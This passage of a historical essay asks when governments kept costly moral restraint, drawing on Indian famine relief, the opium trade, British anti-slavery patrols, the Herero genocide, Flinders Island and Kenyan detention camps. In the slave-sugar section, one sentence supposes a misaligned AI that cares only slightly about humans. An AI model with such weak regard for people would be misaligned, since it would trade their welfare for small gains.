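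In the Orissa famine of 1866, officials relied on private merchants to bring in food and realised too late that the merchants were not doing so. By then the monsoon had closed the ports, and about a million people died. Lord Salisbury, minister for India in London during part of that famine, later said he had never felt free of blame. When the rains failed in Bihar and neighbouring districts in 1873, the viceroy, Lord Northbrook, resolved to prevent deaths whatever the expense.

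His government bought about 450,000 tons of rice, mostly from Burma. Sir Richard Temple, who organised the relief and soon became lieutenant-governor of Bengal, had it carried inland by rail, boat and bullock cart. People who could work earned wages on roads and embankments, and officials gave food to those who could not. Few if any people in the relief area starved. But some scholars estimate that several hundred thousand people, or even as many as 1.5 million, died in nearby princely states and outlying districts.

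Relief cost about 40 million rupees, or £4 million at the official rate of ten rupees to the pound, and wider counts reach about £6.5 million. British officials and newspapers attacked Temple for extravagance. About 100,000 tons of grain remained when the famine ended, and the government had to sell it off cheaply. Critics also feared that Indians would come to expect the government to keep them alive in every drought. Some argued that the harvest had been less bad than Temple believed. If so, he had overspent, and the low death toll is weaker evidence of how well his methods would have worked in a worse famine.

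### The Temple wage, 1876–78

A worse famine began in 1876, when the monsoon failed across southern and western India. Parts of the north suffered in 1877. Lord Lytton had by then replaced Northbrook as viceroy. When the provincial government of Madras began buying grain, as Northbrook had done, Lytton's government objected that this would frighten off private traders. In January 1877 Lytton sent Temple to Madras and Bombay to cut the cost of relief. The government told Temple in his instructions that it could not undertake to save life at any price, because the resulting debt and taxes would do India more harm than the famine.

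Temple cut the pay on relief works to one pound of grain a day plus one anna (a sixteenth of a rupee) for a man, and less for women and children. This became known as the Temple wage. He also tightened the tests of need by requiring able-bodied people to do a full day's hard labour, often at camps some way from home, so that only the desperate would apply. In Bombay, large numbers of labourers walked off the works in protest.

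William Cornish, the chief public health officer in Madras, objected that a man could not do heavy work on a pound of grain. He wanted at least a pound and a half, with vegetables and some protein. Temple answered that people might well survive on less and that the government should find out by trying. In March 1877, after relief workers had lived on that ration for roughly two months, the Madras government raised it to a pound and a quarter of grain and an ounce and a half of lentils, about halfway to what Cornish wanted.

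| | Bihar and neighbouring areas, 1873–74 | Southern and western India, 1876–78 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the affected area | 21.5 million | 58.5 million |
| Spending on relief | £4 million to £6.5 million | Roughly £8 million |
| Spending per person in the area | About 4 to 6 shillings | Under 3 shillings |
| Deaths | Few where relief operated, disputed elsewhere | About 5.6 to 9.6 million |

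The strict operation cost more in total than the generous one because it covered far more people for longer. Per person, it cost about half to three-quarters as much. These per-person figures are rough because the totals are uncertain, and they include many people in both areas who never needed relief.

The death toll of 1876–78 is uncertain. Village officials recorded deaths poorly even in normal years, and registration broke down as people left home to look for food. An official commission estimated in 1880 that British provinces had suffered five and a quarter million more deaths than they would have in ordinary seasons. That figure leaves out the princely states, including Mysore, which may have lost a fifth of its people. Many victims died of cholera, or of malaria after the rains returned in 1877, and scholars disagree about how many of them would have survived if properly fed. Nobody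 can say how many deaths the Temple wage caused, because many people died without reaching a relief camp and the ration rose partway through. Even the lowest estimates, though, are far above the death toll in Bihar.

### Why did relief become stricter?

Belief in free trade was not enough to produce the stricter policy of 1876–78, though it gets much of the blame. Lytton let merchants export grain while people starved, but Northbrook had also refused to stop exports in 1873, against the advice of the governor of Bengal. Northbrook reconciled free trade with relief by having the government buy rice. Lytton did hold the doctrine more rigidly.

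The change of viceroy matters more. Northbrook had resolved to save life at any expense, and Lytton had made no such commitment. But Temple ran relief in both famines, and his conduct changed about as much as the government's. He had been attacked for spending too much in Bihar, and the viceroy who sent him south wanted economy. Another expensive operation might have ended his career. He became governor of Bombay a few months into his mission. Temple may really have concluded that he had been wasteful in 1874, but his superiors had also made generosity much riskier for his career, and either could explain his conduct.

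Salisbury also links the two famines. He became minister for India again in February 1874, while relief in Bihar was under way, and stayed until the spring of 1878. Although he had blamed himself for Orissa, he accepted Lytton's measures to save money.

The government also had money troubles. The famine of 1876–78 covered a much larger area than Bihar's and reduced land revenue just as relief spending went up. The silver rupee was losing value against gold, in which India had to pay its debts and pensions in Britain. If cost decided whether rulers gave relief, a government willing to spend £6 million on Bihar might well have refused to spend the £11 million to £18 million needed to provide as much per person in 1876–78.

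Yet the government soon found a larger sum for war. Lytton invaded Afghanistan in November 1878, and the war cost more than £15 million. He had expected it to cost far less, so he never chose directly between that sum and famine relief. But the government paid the bills, with some help from Britain, and used money from new taxes that it had justified as insurance against famine. Shortage of money can explain some economy in 1877, but not why officials tried to discover the smallest ration on which a labourer could survive.

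The commission of 1880 accepted that the state had a duty to relieve famine and recommended rations closer to Cornish's than to Temple's. The provinces wrote its proposals into standing famine codes, which set out when officials should open relief works and what they should pay. The codes made relief more predictable, but they kept the principle that relief should be unattractive enough to deter anyone who could manage without it.

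### Indian opium and the Chinese market

Most of the harm from India's opium trade fell on people in China, who were not British subjects. The case is still useful because the British openly debated whether to give up a specific source of revenue on moral grounds, and eventually did.

In Bengal the government licensed peasants to grow poppies, advanced them money, bought the whole crop at a price it set, and auctioned the finished opium in Calcutta, mainly to exporters. It also taxed opium from the princely states of western India on its way to Bombay. Around 1880 opium brought in about a seventh of the government's gross revenue, and for much of the century only the taxes on land and salt brought in more.

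A society founded in 1874, with strong Quaker support, campaigned to end the opium trade. In April 1891 the House of Commons voted by 160 to 130 for a motion that called the opium revenue morally indefensible. Another member then proposed that Britain make up India's loss. Time ran out before the House could settle the question, so the motion never took effect. A majority had condemned the revenue when the loss would fall on the Indian treasury. Parliament had spent British taxpayers' money on suppressing the slave trade, but it did not offer to spend any on ending the opium trade.

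In 1893 an anti-opium member of Parliament asked for a royal commission on how India could do without its opium revenue. William Gladstone, the prime minister, changed the question to whether India should ban opium except for medical use, and told the commission to consider the cost. The commission heard more than 700 witnesses and reported in 1895. The majority found that most Indian users took opium in moderation and came to little harm, that Indians did not want a ban, and that they would resent paying new taxes to replace the revenue. One of the nine members dissented.

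Campaigners called the report a whitewash and complained that Indian officials had chosen and coached many of the witnesses. Some later historians think it fairly summarized the evidence about India, where people mostly swallowed opium in small doses instead of smoking it. But the commission spent much less effort on China, where most of the revenue came from and the moral case against the trade was strongest.

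The Commons condemned the opium trade with China again in May 1906, this time without a vote against, and asked the government to end it soon. The Liberals had just won a huge majority. John Morley, the new minister for India, said that Britain would cooperate if China seriously wanted to restrict opium, even at some loss to India. That September the Chinese government ordered its people to stop growing and smoking the drug within ten years. Under the 1907 agreement, India would cut its exports by 5,100 chests a year from 1908. This was a tenth of what China had been buying, so the trade would end in ten years. Britain could stop the reductions after three years if China was not cutting its own production to match.

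### Had the scruple become cheap?

Ending India's opium trade with China would have been harder in 1880 than in 1907. Opium's share of gross revenue had dropped below a tenth by the early 1890s and was somewhat lower by 1907. By then Chinese farmers were growing perhaps ten times as much opium as India sent to China, so India's market there was likely to shrink anyway. The falling rupee had strained India's budget in the early 1890s, but the government stabilised the currency and ran surpluses in most of the years just before the 1907 agreement to end the trade.

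Cost alone does not easily explain the timing. Opium's share of revenue fell much more between 1880 and 1891 than between 1891 and 1907, so if that share had decided the matter, the government should have been nearly as willing to act in the 1890s. The surpluses explain part of the difference, but politics had changed too. The Liberal majority of 1906 included many supporters of the anti-opium campaign, and China was now making its own effort against opium. Officials had long argued that if India stopped exporting, Chinese growers or other foreign suppliers would replace it, leaving India poorer and China no better off. The Chinese edict weakened that argument, because giving up the revenue was easier to defend if it might reduce opium smoking.

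I think the fall in cost made the agreement possible, and moral pressure and China's decision brought it about. Without the campaigners, the government would probably have kept collecting the declining revenue, since even in 1907 it was giving up several million pounds a year. Some of those who stood to pay for the agreement supported it. Gopal Krishna Gokhale, a leading Indian nationalist, told the viceroy's council that he had always felt humiliated by money made from the ruin of the Chinese.

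The revenue loss also came slowly. As exports fell, buyers bid up the price of the remaining chests so sharply that opium revenue rose for a time. A second agreement in 1911 sped up the export cuts, and India stopped selling for the Chinese market in 1913. It kept selling opium to its own people, and it sold to other parts of Asia until 1935.

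## Why did Britain pay so much to suppress the slave trade?

Unlike the campaign against opium, the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain itself a great deal. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, when British ships were carrying about half of the enslaved Africans crossing the Atlantic. It then worked for sixty years to stop other countries' slave ships. The captives on those ships had nothing to offer Britain and could not threaten it. If scruples lasted only while they required little sacrifice, Britain should have lost interest soon after 1815, when the Napoleonic Wars ended and the navy no longer had a military reason to seize foreign ships.

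In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape studied Britain's campaign because they knew of no state that had sacrificed more for a moral cause abroad. They estimated that about 5,000 Britons died, most of them from disease, and that the campaign cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

### What the campaign cost

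Kaufmann and Pape reached their figure by adding up eight kinds of loss.

| Loss | Average share of national income per year |
| --- | --- |
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
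| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

These losses add up to 1.95%, but Kaufmann and Pape give a total of 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa. They may have left those exports out because the slave-trade figure already includes goods sold to slave traders. They do not explain how they estimated each loss.

The West Africa Squadron's patrols for slave ships account for only part of the smallest item in the total, the 0.05%. The historian Alan Lester complains that admirers of the navy misuse the total. People raising money for a memorial in Portsmouth claimed that the squadron took 2% of national income and half the naval budget. Lester quotes another historian, David Eltis, who found that about 15% of the navy's warships and nearly 10% of its men were working against the slave trade at the peak of the effort in the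 mid-1840s.

Most of the total is business that Britain gave up, which is a real cost of restraint, but the figures may exaggerate it. A merchant who stopped selling cloth to slave traders could sell something to somebody else, so the country lost only the difference in profit, which is usually much less than the value of the lost sales. Britons paid about 0.38% of national income through higher sugar prices and taxes for the campaign and the compensation. Even that is more than rich countries typically gave between 1975 and 1996 in development aid without commercial strings, which Kaufmann and Pape put at 0.23%. Norway, the most generous donor, gave about 0.8%.

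The campaign also carried military risks. Britain had a war scare with the United States in 1841 and fought a short undeclared war with Brazil in 1850. It also quarrelled with France, where the public resented British searches of French ships. Kaufmann and Pape partly blame this quarrel for the Crimean War, because it pushed Britain towards an alliance with Russia that later led the tsar to misjudge British intentions. Their explanation is hard to test because it depends on a long chain of causes.

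### Twenty million pounds for the slave owners

In 1833 Parliament passed an act to free more than 800,000 enslaved people in the British colonies and voted £20 million to compensate their owners. That was about 40% of the government's annual revenue and roughly 5% of GDP. Britain's national debt was already more than twice its GDP, and officials expected that paying off the compensation would require a 4% rise in all taxes for ten years. The government borrowed the money and finished repaying the debt in 2015, according to economist Alex Tabarrok's *The British War on Slavery* (Marginal Revolution, 2025).

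British taxpayers bore the £20 million cost of compensating slave owners. The country had no income tax in 1833, so much of the burden fell on ordinary people through taxes on what they bought, and working-class radicals objected to paying rich planters. Most abolitionists also opposed compensation, because they thought nobody could legitimately own a person. Parliament paid largely because its members, most of them still upper-class, did not want to set a precedent for taking private property without compensation. The payment is therefore evidence of respect for property as well as concern for the enslaved.

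The enslaved people received no money. The act also made most of them work for their former owners as "apprentices" for several more years, so their labour was part of what the owners received for freeing them. Abolitionists complained that the country had paid for emancipation without getting it, and after more petitions the government ended apprenticeship in 1838.

Compensation gave slave owners much less reason to fight. Charles V had offered Peru's encomenderos very little for what the New Laws would take from their families, and they killed his viceroy. British planters were also weaker, with perhaps twelve to nineteen firm supporters in the Commons by 1833.

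Enslaved people had made slavery riskier for their owners by rebelling, most recently in Jamaica in 1831. An unfinished draft by Leon-Ablan (2024), *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, compares members of Parliament by how many of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had revolts. Members with more of these constituents were more likely to vote for abolition. Fear of further revolts may have helped pass the 1833 abolition act, but it cannot explain why Britain sent ships to rescue captives on their way to Cuba and Brazil.

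### Was slavery already failing?

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain had given up much less than it appeared to. In his view, the sugar islands were in decline, and ending the slave trade and then slavery served the interests of British industrial capitalism. If he was right, Britain is no exception to the cost rule, because it acted on its conscience only once this was cheap or even profitable.

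Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had destroyed a thriving business. British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07. Kaufmann and Pape, who draw on Drescher's figures, say scholars now consider the idea of a declining slave economy discredited. Yet the historian James Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), describes a general consensus that Britain acted for economic reasons, and traces it to Williams.

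Williams's argument looks stronger for 1833 than for 1807, because sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in the thirty-five years after Britain banned the slave trade. But production in competing slave economies more than tripled over the same period. British planters were falling behind largely because they could no longer import slaves, so a government that cared only about trade might have let them import slaves again. Howard Temperley, a historian quoted by The Victorian Web, similarly argues that Britain could have dominated the slave trade and outproduced Cuba and Brazil.

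Self-interest explains the timing of the 1807 ban better than the ban itself. The Commons had narrowly rejected abolition bills in six years between 1795 and 1805, when conservatives associated any reform with the French Revolution. By 1807 Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies, and the naval victory at Trafalgar had removed the threat of invasion. Blackburn adds in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that Parliament expected the United States to end slave imports in 1808 and did not want the Americans to take the moral credit. Abolition no longer looked dangerous, but it still meant giving up a lot of trade.

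### From disapproval to action

According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it until the 1780s. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the magazine Asterisk that people often hold a value without acting on it, and rarely organise around what they think is right. He compares eighteenth-century attitudes to slavery with attitudes to eating meat today. He thinks many people know that eating meat is cruel and unnecessary, but do it anyway because everyone does.

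Brown credits the American Revolution with turning disapproval of slavery into a political issue. British writers blamed American planters for slavery and Americans blamed British slave merchants, so each side had a reason to publicise a wrong that both had preferred to ignore. The campaigners had other motives too. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was in his early twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown can think of only one abolitionist, the American Quaker Anthony Benezet, to whom abolition mattered more than any other purpose, but Brown does not conclude that the others were insincere.

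Kaufmann and Pape emphasise a religious purpose. The antislavery movement drew most of its strength from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. The law kept Dissenters out of the universities and many public offices, and they came to see the Church, the aristocracy and the planters as parts of one corrupt system. The Church itself owned two slave plantations in Barbados, and colonial authorities persecuted Dissenting missionaries who preached to slaves.

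Many abolitionists, including evangelicals within the Church of England, also believed that God punished nations for their sins. Some thought the loss of the American colonies had been such a punishment. In 1807 the lawyer James Stephen told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the cause of God's anger. People who believed this thought saving the country was well worth losing the sugar trade. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that common humanity alone would not have made them accept such losses. They also point out that abolitionists knew little about African cultures and wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and obedient workers. Brown agrees that abolitionists hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted.

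Kaufmann and Pape probably separate religious fear from common humanity too sharply. Abolitionists feared God would punish Britain for slavery because they thought it wronged the slaves, and that fear made ending it urgent. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade because it was inhumane, even though they expected abolition to reduce their sales to Africa. *Rational Dissent, Enlightenment, and Abolition of the British Slave Trade* (Page 2011) also describes a more intellectual group of Dissenters, whose abolitionism owed a good deal to the Enlightenment.

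### How a minority kept governments to the policy

Convinced abolitionists never came close to a majority in Parliament. Before 1807 they had about thirty reliable votes in the Commons, roughly as many as the planters and slave merchants. They pressured other members with petitions, collecting about 390,000 signatures in 1791–92, equal to nearly a fifth of all adult men, at a time when few men could vote. Conservatives who feared demands for a wider franchise found it safer to give way on the slave trade, since most of the people who would lose from abolition lived overseas.

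Electoral reform in 1832 gave Dissenters much more power. The three largest groups of Dissenters made up only about 6% of adults but about 21% of the electorate, because many Dissenters were middle-class men who gained the vote. In the general elections from 1835 to 1857, the two main parties were between 4 and 16 percentage points apart, so either party could lose office by offending Dissenters.

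Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting bargain a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes, each supporting something the other wants. Moral campaigners disagree about most other questions, so they have no block of votes to trade. A party that adopts their cause has to accept the expense and hope the public rewards it with approval and votes at the next election.

Abolitionist opposition helped bring down Lord Melbourne's Whig government in 1841. Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, and Melbourne proposed to remove the difference. Abolitionists objected that Britons would then buy sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil. The Conservative leader, Robert Peel, took their side, and thirty-three Whigs deserted Melbourne. Commercial interest also played a part, since West Indian planters wanted to keep the higher duties on their competitors.

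The navy kept sending more ships, although the patrols achieved little. It had fewer than ten off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty from 1844. Slavers switched to the flags of countries that would not let Britain search their ships, and they took an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. In 1850 the MP William Hutt proposed withdrawing the squadron, but the Commons rejected the proposal.

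*The long campaign*, a paper by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan that Tabarrok summarises in Marginal Revolution, examines why Britain kept up its patrols against the slave trade. Gwee and Tan used archival records to trace the size of the patrols over time, and examined how members of Parliament voted on proposals to end them. They found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but brought Britain no direct economic benefit. Gwee and Tan judge them modestly successful at best, and think the slave trade fell sharply only because Brazil passed a new law against it in 1850, partly under British pressure.

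It is hard to tell from voting records whether a member acted on principle or feared losing his seat. A member who hated the slave trade and a member who needed Dissenters' votes would both have opposed Hutt. The prime minister, Lord John Russell, had also threatened to resign if Hutt won, which gave his supporters another reason to keep the squadron. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on electoral pressure than Gwee and Tan do. But the voters applying that pressure were acting on a scruple, so in both accounts the patrols continued because of moral conviction.

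Britain paid for patrols off West Africa for decades, but it reduced them when the navy needed ships for its wars. Tabarrok stresses that some ships stayed there even during the Opium Wars and the Crimean War, but Eltis found that the patrols shrank sharply in 1840, as the navy prepared to fight China, and again during the Crimean War.

### Slave-grown sugar

In 1846, five years after Melbourne's government fell, Parliament voted to equalise the sugar duties. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the higher duties on foreign sugar had cost British consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year since 1835. Over eleven years, that comes to nearly three times the compensation paid to slave owners. Free traders had mobilised the public against expensive food, and this was the only time after 1835 that abolitionists faced an opposing mass campaign.

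Absell's *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* shows, from monthly prices and imports between 1840 and 1853, that British consumers gained considerably from cheaper sugar. They gained because Britain traded more with countries that used slaves. Planters in Cuba and Brazil responded to British demand by buying more Africans, so British shoppers helped to pay for slave voyages while the navy was trying to stop them. By the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the trade's peak in the 1780s.

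Parliament gave up the expensive policy, the sugar duties, in 1846 and kept the cheaper one, the patrols, diplomacy and courts, in 1850. The cheaper policy took 0.05% of national income, probably less than £500,000 a year on average, under a tenth of what the sugar duties had been costing consumers. Britain's campaign is the best counterexample to the cost rule, but even there cost seems to have affected which sacrifices lasted.

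Many Britons would have given another reason for treating sugar and slave ships differently. Huzzey (2012), in *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities*, finds that people felt obliged to act mainly when they thought their own nation was complicit. The peace settlement after the Napoleonic Wars made them feel responsible for other countries' slave trading, but few felt responsible for the slavery behind the goods they imported. Thomas Babington Macaulay, the son of a leading abolitionist, told the Commons in 1845 that his special obligation concerning slavery had ended when slavery ended in British territory. Britain also bought most of its raw cotton from the American South, where slaves grew it, and no government tried to stop that trade.

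This narrow view of responsibility was also convenient, since a wider one would have made sugar and clothes more expensive, but it was not just an excuse for saving money. Kaufmann and Pape argue that abolitionists acted largely to cleanse their own nation of sin. If so, they were willing to pay so much because they feared for Britain, and they had less reason to care about foreigners' slaves, whose suffering did not seem to be Britain's fault.

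The costly parts of the campaign could last as long as they did only because some people cared about slavery more than almost anything else in politics. By 1831 the national Anti-Slavery Society had links to 1,300 local societies. In the 1832 election, abolitionists published lists of candidates who had promised to vote for emancipation, and at least 140 of those candidates won seats. Wesleyan Methodists, who leaned conservative on most questions, voted mainly on this one. Someone who cared only slightly about slavery, as some people hope a misaligned AI would care about humans, could have disapproved of it all their life and still bought slave-grown sugar because it was cheaper.

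## When did restraint fail although it would have cost little?

Some governments have spent money to harm people who were useful to them. Between 1904 and 1908, for example, the German army destroyed most of the Herero people of South West Africa, now Namibia, although the settlers there wanted them as workers. This is harder to fit with the cost rule than the money abolitionists got Britain to spend on people who could offer it nothing in return, because even a ruler without scruples should leave its subjects alone if it gains nothing by harming them.

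### The Herero war

Germany took South West Africa in the 1880s and intended it for German settlers. Jürgen Zimmerer's *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century* (2024) reports that 70,000 to 80,000 Herero, who were cattle herders, and 15,000 to 20,000 Nama lived there in the late nineteenth century. Germans defrauded the Herero, seized more and more of their land, and raped or murdered some of them. On 12 January 1904 the Herero revolted. They killed 123 Germans by Zimmerer's count, or about 150 according to the editorial commentary on *Letter from Samuel Maharero, Paramount Chief of the Herero People* (1904). Herero leaders had ordered their men to spare women, children and missionaries. The men almost always did, but Germans heard rumours that they had not.

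The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to crush the revolt but keep the Herero alive. In February he warned Berlin against people calling for their annihilation. He argued that nobody could simply exterminate sixty or seventy thousand people, and that the colony needed them to raise cattle and above all to work for Germans. His own plan was still harsh, since he wanted the Herero to be "politically dead", disarmed and confined to reserves just large enough to live on. That plan would have given the settlers most of the land and a workforce, so Germany had very little more to gain by killing the Herero.

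Berlin gave the command to Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha, who had fought in colonial wars in East Africa and China and believed that a race war was coming. When he reached the colony, Leutwein urged him to negotiate and again raised the need for labour. Trotha replied that this was supposed to be a white settlers' colony, so the whites should do the work themselves.

On 11 August 1904 Trotha attacked at Waterberg, where a large part of the Herero had gathered with their families and herds, apparently expecting a peace offer. Most broke out and fled east into the Omaheke, a semi-desert with very little water. German troops drove them further in, shot stragglers and occupied the waterholes along its edge. On 2 October Trotha proclaimed that his men would shoot any Herero found in German territory, armed or unarmed, and would no longer take in women and children. He told his soldiers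 to fire over the heads of the women and children to make them run away, but they could run only into the desert, where thousands died of thirst. Two days later he wrote to the General Staff, "I believe that the nation as such must be destroyed". Some writers have since denied that Trotha issued an extermination order, but *The great General of the Kaiser* cites a copy of it in the Herero language from the Botswana National Archives.

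Berlin withdrew Trotha's order in December. *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)* mentions a public outcry in Germany, and the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the Kaiser that the order was un-Christian. But Bülow also argued that it was impractical, bad for the colony's economy and damaging to Germany's reputation. Zimmerer thinks humanitarian concern had nothing to do with the withdrawal. Typhus and malaria had weakened the troops, who could not watch the whole edge of the desert, and the Nama had risen too. Alfred von Schlieffen, the army's chief of staff, wrote that one could approve of Trotha's intentions but he lacked the power to carry them out. Some people in Berlin may have had scruples about the order, but Berlin withdrew it only once the army was failing to carry it out.

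The army then put the surviving Herero, and later the Nama, into camps and made them work for the state and for private employers. By its own figures, 7,682 prisoners, between 30 and 50 per cent of those it interned, died between October 1904 and March 1907. On Shark Island, off the cold southern coast, it made almost 500 prisoners blast rock for a quay, but soon so few were fit to work that the blasting had to stop. Hans Tecklenburg, the deputy governor, wrote in 1905 that the more the Herero suffered, the less they would want to rebel again for generations. He added that so many deaths were an economic loss.

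Estimates of the Herero dead range from about 40,000 to 80,000, and about 10,000 Nama died, roughly half their people. The highest Herero estimate is probably too high, since a German count in 1911 still found about 15,000 Herero. Leutwein, whom Berlin had more or less forced out, concluded that Germany had spent several hundred million marks to destroy all of the colony's cattle economy and two-thirds of its African workforce. Only mining, the third thing the colony's economy rested on, was left intact.

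### Flinders Island

British officials in Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, wanted to keep the island's Aboriginal people alive, though only after colonists had taken most of their country. Perhaps 3,000 to 7,000 Aboriginal people lived there when the British arrived in 1803. In the 1820s settlers spread their sheep over the clans' hunting grounds, and stockmen abducted Aboriginal women. The clans speared colonists and burned their huts. In this conflict, known as the Black War, the clans had killed more than 200 colonists by early 1832. Colonists killed perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people, though nobody kept a proper count.

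The cost rule explains the war well enough, because wool made the grasslands valuable. But in November 1830 the Colonial Secretary in London, Sir George Murray, wrote that the extinction of the Aboriginal people would leave an indelible stain on the British government's character. The lieutenant-governor, George Arthur, had declared martial law in 1828. In the southern spring of 1830 he sent about 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the settled districts in a line to drive the remaining clans onto a peninsula. The operation cost around £30,000, about half the colony's annual budget, and captured two people.

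George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, did much better by talking. Between 1830 and 1834 he travelled through the bush with Aboriginal guides and persuaded most of the survivors to give themselves up. He seems to have told some of them that they would be able to return to their own country. The government instead sent about 200 people to islands in Bass Strait. Around 25 died on the way, and about 180 lived at Wybalenna, the settlement the government opened on Flinders Island in 1833.

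The people at Wybalenna got rations, clothes, cottages, a doctor, a school and a chapel. Robinson, who took charge in 1835, gave them new names and tried to turn them into Christian villagers. Two Aboriginal youths, Thomas Brune and Walter George Arthur, handwrote a newspaper under his supervision, much of it praising him. But towards the end of 1837 Brune wrote about how many people were dying, and asked why the others did not beg the king to take them all away. The water was poor, the huts were damp, and chest infections spread quickly among people living close together. About 130 people died there in fourteen years, and few babies survived.

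In 1846 Walter George Arthur and seven others petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they were not prisoners but free people who had given up their country by agreement and had kept their side of it. The next year the government closed Wybalenna and moved the 47 survivors to Oyster Cove, a disused convict station south of Hobart, where most of them died within a decade or so. Truganini, one of Robinson's former guides, outlived the others and died in 1876. Many people then wrongly called her the last Aboriginal Tasmanian. Most Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from women who lived with sealers or settlers, outside the government's care.

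In 1828 Arthur had thought of reserving a remote part of the main island for the clans, and he later called it a fatal error that the British had not made a treaty with them at the start. A reserve would have needed land that settlers might want and police to keep settlers out, while Flinders Island needed neither. The government cared enough to feed people on an island where they were in nobody's way, but not enough to give back any of the country where they had been healthy, so V in the cost rule was above zero but small.

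### The Kenya Emergency

In Kenya, officials permitted things they would otherwise have punished because they feared a revolt. Mau Mau was a secret movement, mainly of Kikuyu, whose members swore an oath to fight for land and freedom. The governor, Sir Evelyn Baring, declared an Emergency on 20 October 1952, twenty years after the government had broken its promise about reserves at Kakamega. The fighters killed 32 white civilians and about 1,800 African civilians. Many settlers lived on isolated farms with Kikuyu servants. After fighters killed a couple and their six-year-old son in January 1953, a crowd of settlers marched on Baring's residence to demand harsher measures.

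Emergency regulations let the government detain suspects without trial. In April 1954 it detained 16,500 people in Nairobi in a single operation, according to *Mutua & Ors v The Foreign & Commonwealth Office* (McCombe, 2011), a High Court judgment on claims by former detainees. It also moved more than a million Kikuyu into guarded villages behind barbed wire, according to the historian Caroline Elkins, who gave evidence for the claimants. Courts sentenced more than a thousand men to hang. In January 1955 Baring telegraphed the Colonial Secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, about prisoners who had been burned alive, The Independent reported.

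Fear alone does not seem to explain the violence, which continued after the security forces captured the leading Mau Mau general in October 1956 and the army withdrew from the fighting. Tens of thousands of people were still in the camps, and the government would not release them until they cooperated, which usually meant confessing that they had taken the Mau Mau oath. That December a prison officer, John Cowan, began testing what officials called the dilution technique. Staff separated a few defiant detainees from the rest and, with the help of detainees who had already confessed, used force on them until they obeyed. Elkins says the Colonial Office approved the technique although it knew that a detainee had died. The British government disputed much of her account, and McCombe did not decide who was right, but he noted that nobody had offered any evidence against the claimants' accounts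 of torture, rape and castration.

Eric Griffith-Jones, Kenya's attorney general, had to decide how much of this was legal. The Guardian's *Sins of colonialists lay concealed for decades in secret archive* (2012) describes the memorandum he sent Baring in June 1957. He advised that guards should hit detainees mainly on the upper body and avoid the spleen, liver and kidneys, and that the men doing the beating should stay "collected, balanced and dispassionate". He also wrote, "If we are going to sin, we must sin quietly", though The Conversation's *Kenya* dates that remark to 1953. According to Kenneth Kwama, Baring passed the memorandum to Lennox-Boyd with a letter claiming that "violent shock" was the only way to deal with Mau Mau.

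Griffith-Jones plainly thought the beatings were wrong, or at least that other people would. He was trying to protect officials from moral objections in London, where members of Parliament were already asking questions. A governor who behaves well only because he fears disgrace has no reason to do so if nobody will find out. Secrecy let the officials who ran the camps harm detainees with less risk to themselves, even if nobody's convictions changed.

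### Eleven deaths at Hola

Hola, a remote camp in eastern Kenya, held detainees whom the government considered beyond persuasion. In February 1959 Cowan drew up a plan to make them work on an irrigation scheme. Guards were to take them out about twenty at a time. If they refused to go, the guards were to manhandle them to the site and force them to work.

Hansard (1959) records that on 17 February the commissioner of prisons, J. H. Lewis, warned the minister of defence in Nairobi that under the plan "someone might get hurt or even killed", and asked for the colony's Security Council to consider it. The alternative, he wrote, was to "let them stew", at the risk that they would influence convicts and the more cooperative detainees in the open camp. By Lewis's account, then, restraint risked a loss of discipline among other prisoners in one camp. The minister did not consult the council. He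 and the minister for African affairs approved the plan, on condition that Lewis had enough warders to deal with any trouble.

On 3 March guards marched 85 men out and beat them with batons. Ten died that day and one later, and more than twenty others were injured. After a meeting that Baring chaired, the government announced that the men had died after drinking from a water cart. The inquest found that they had died of shock and bleeding from the beatings. The attorney general said he could not prosecute anyone, because the surviving detainees would not help identify the guards. Dingle Foot, a Labour member of Parliament, pointed out that as far as those detainees knew, the same guards would be in charge of them indefinitely.

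After Hola the camp commandant had to retire but kept his gratuity, and Lewis was reprimanded and retired a few weeks early. When the Commons debated Hola for a second time, on the night of 27 July, the Labour MP Barbara Castle compared their lenient treatment with how the government had treated a man who had chaired a settlement board in Kenya. He had said publicly that European investors were losing confidence in the colony, and the government had forced him to resign within 24 hours.

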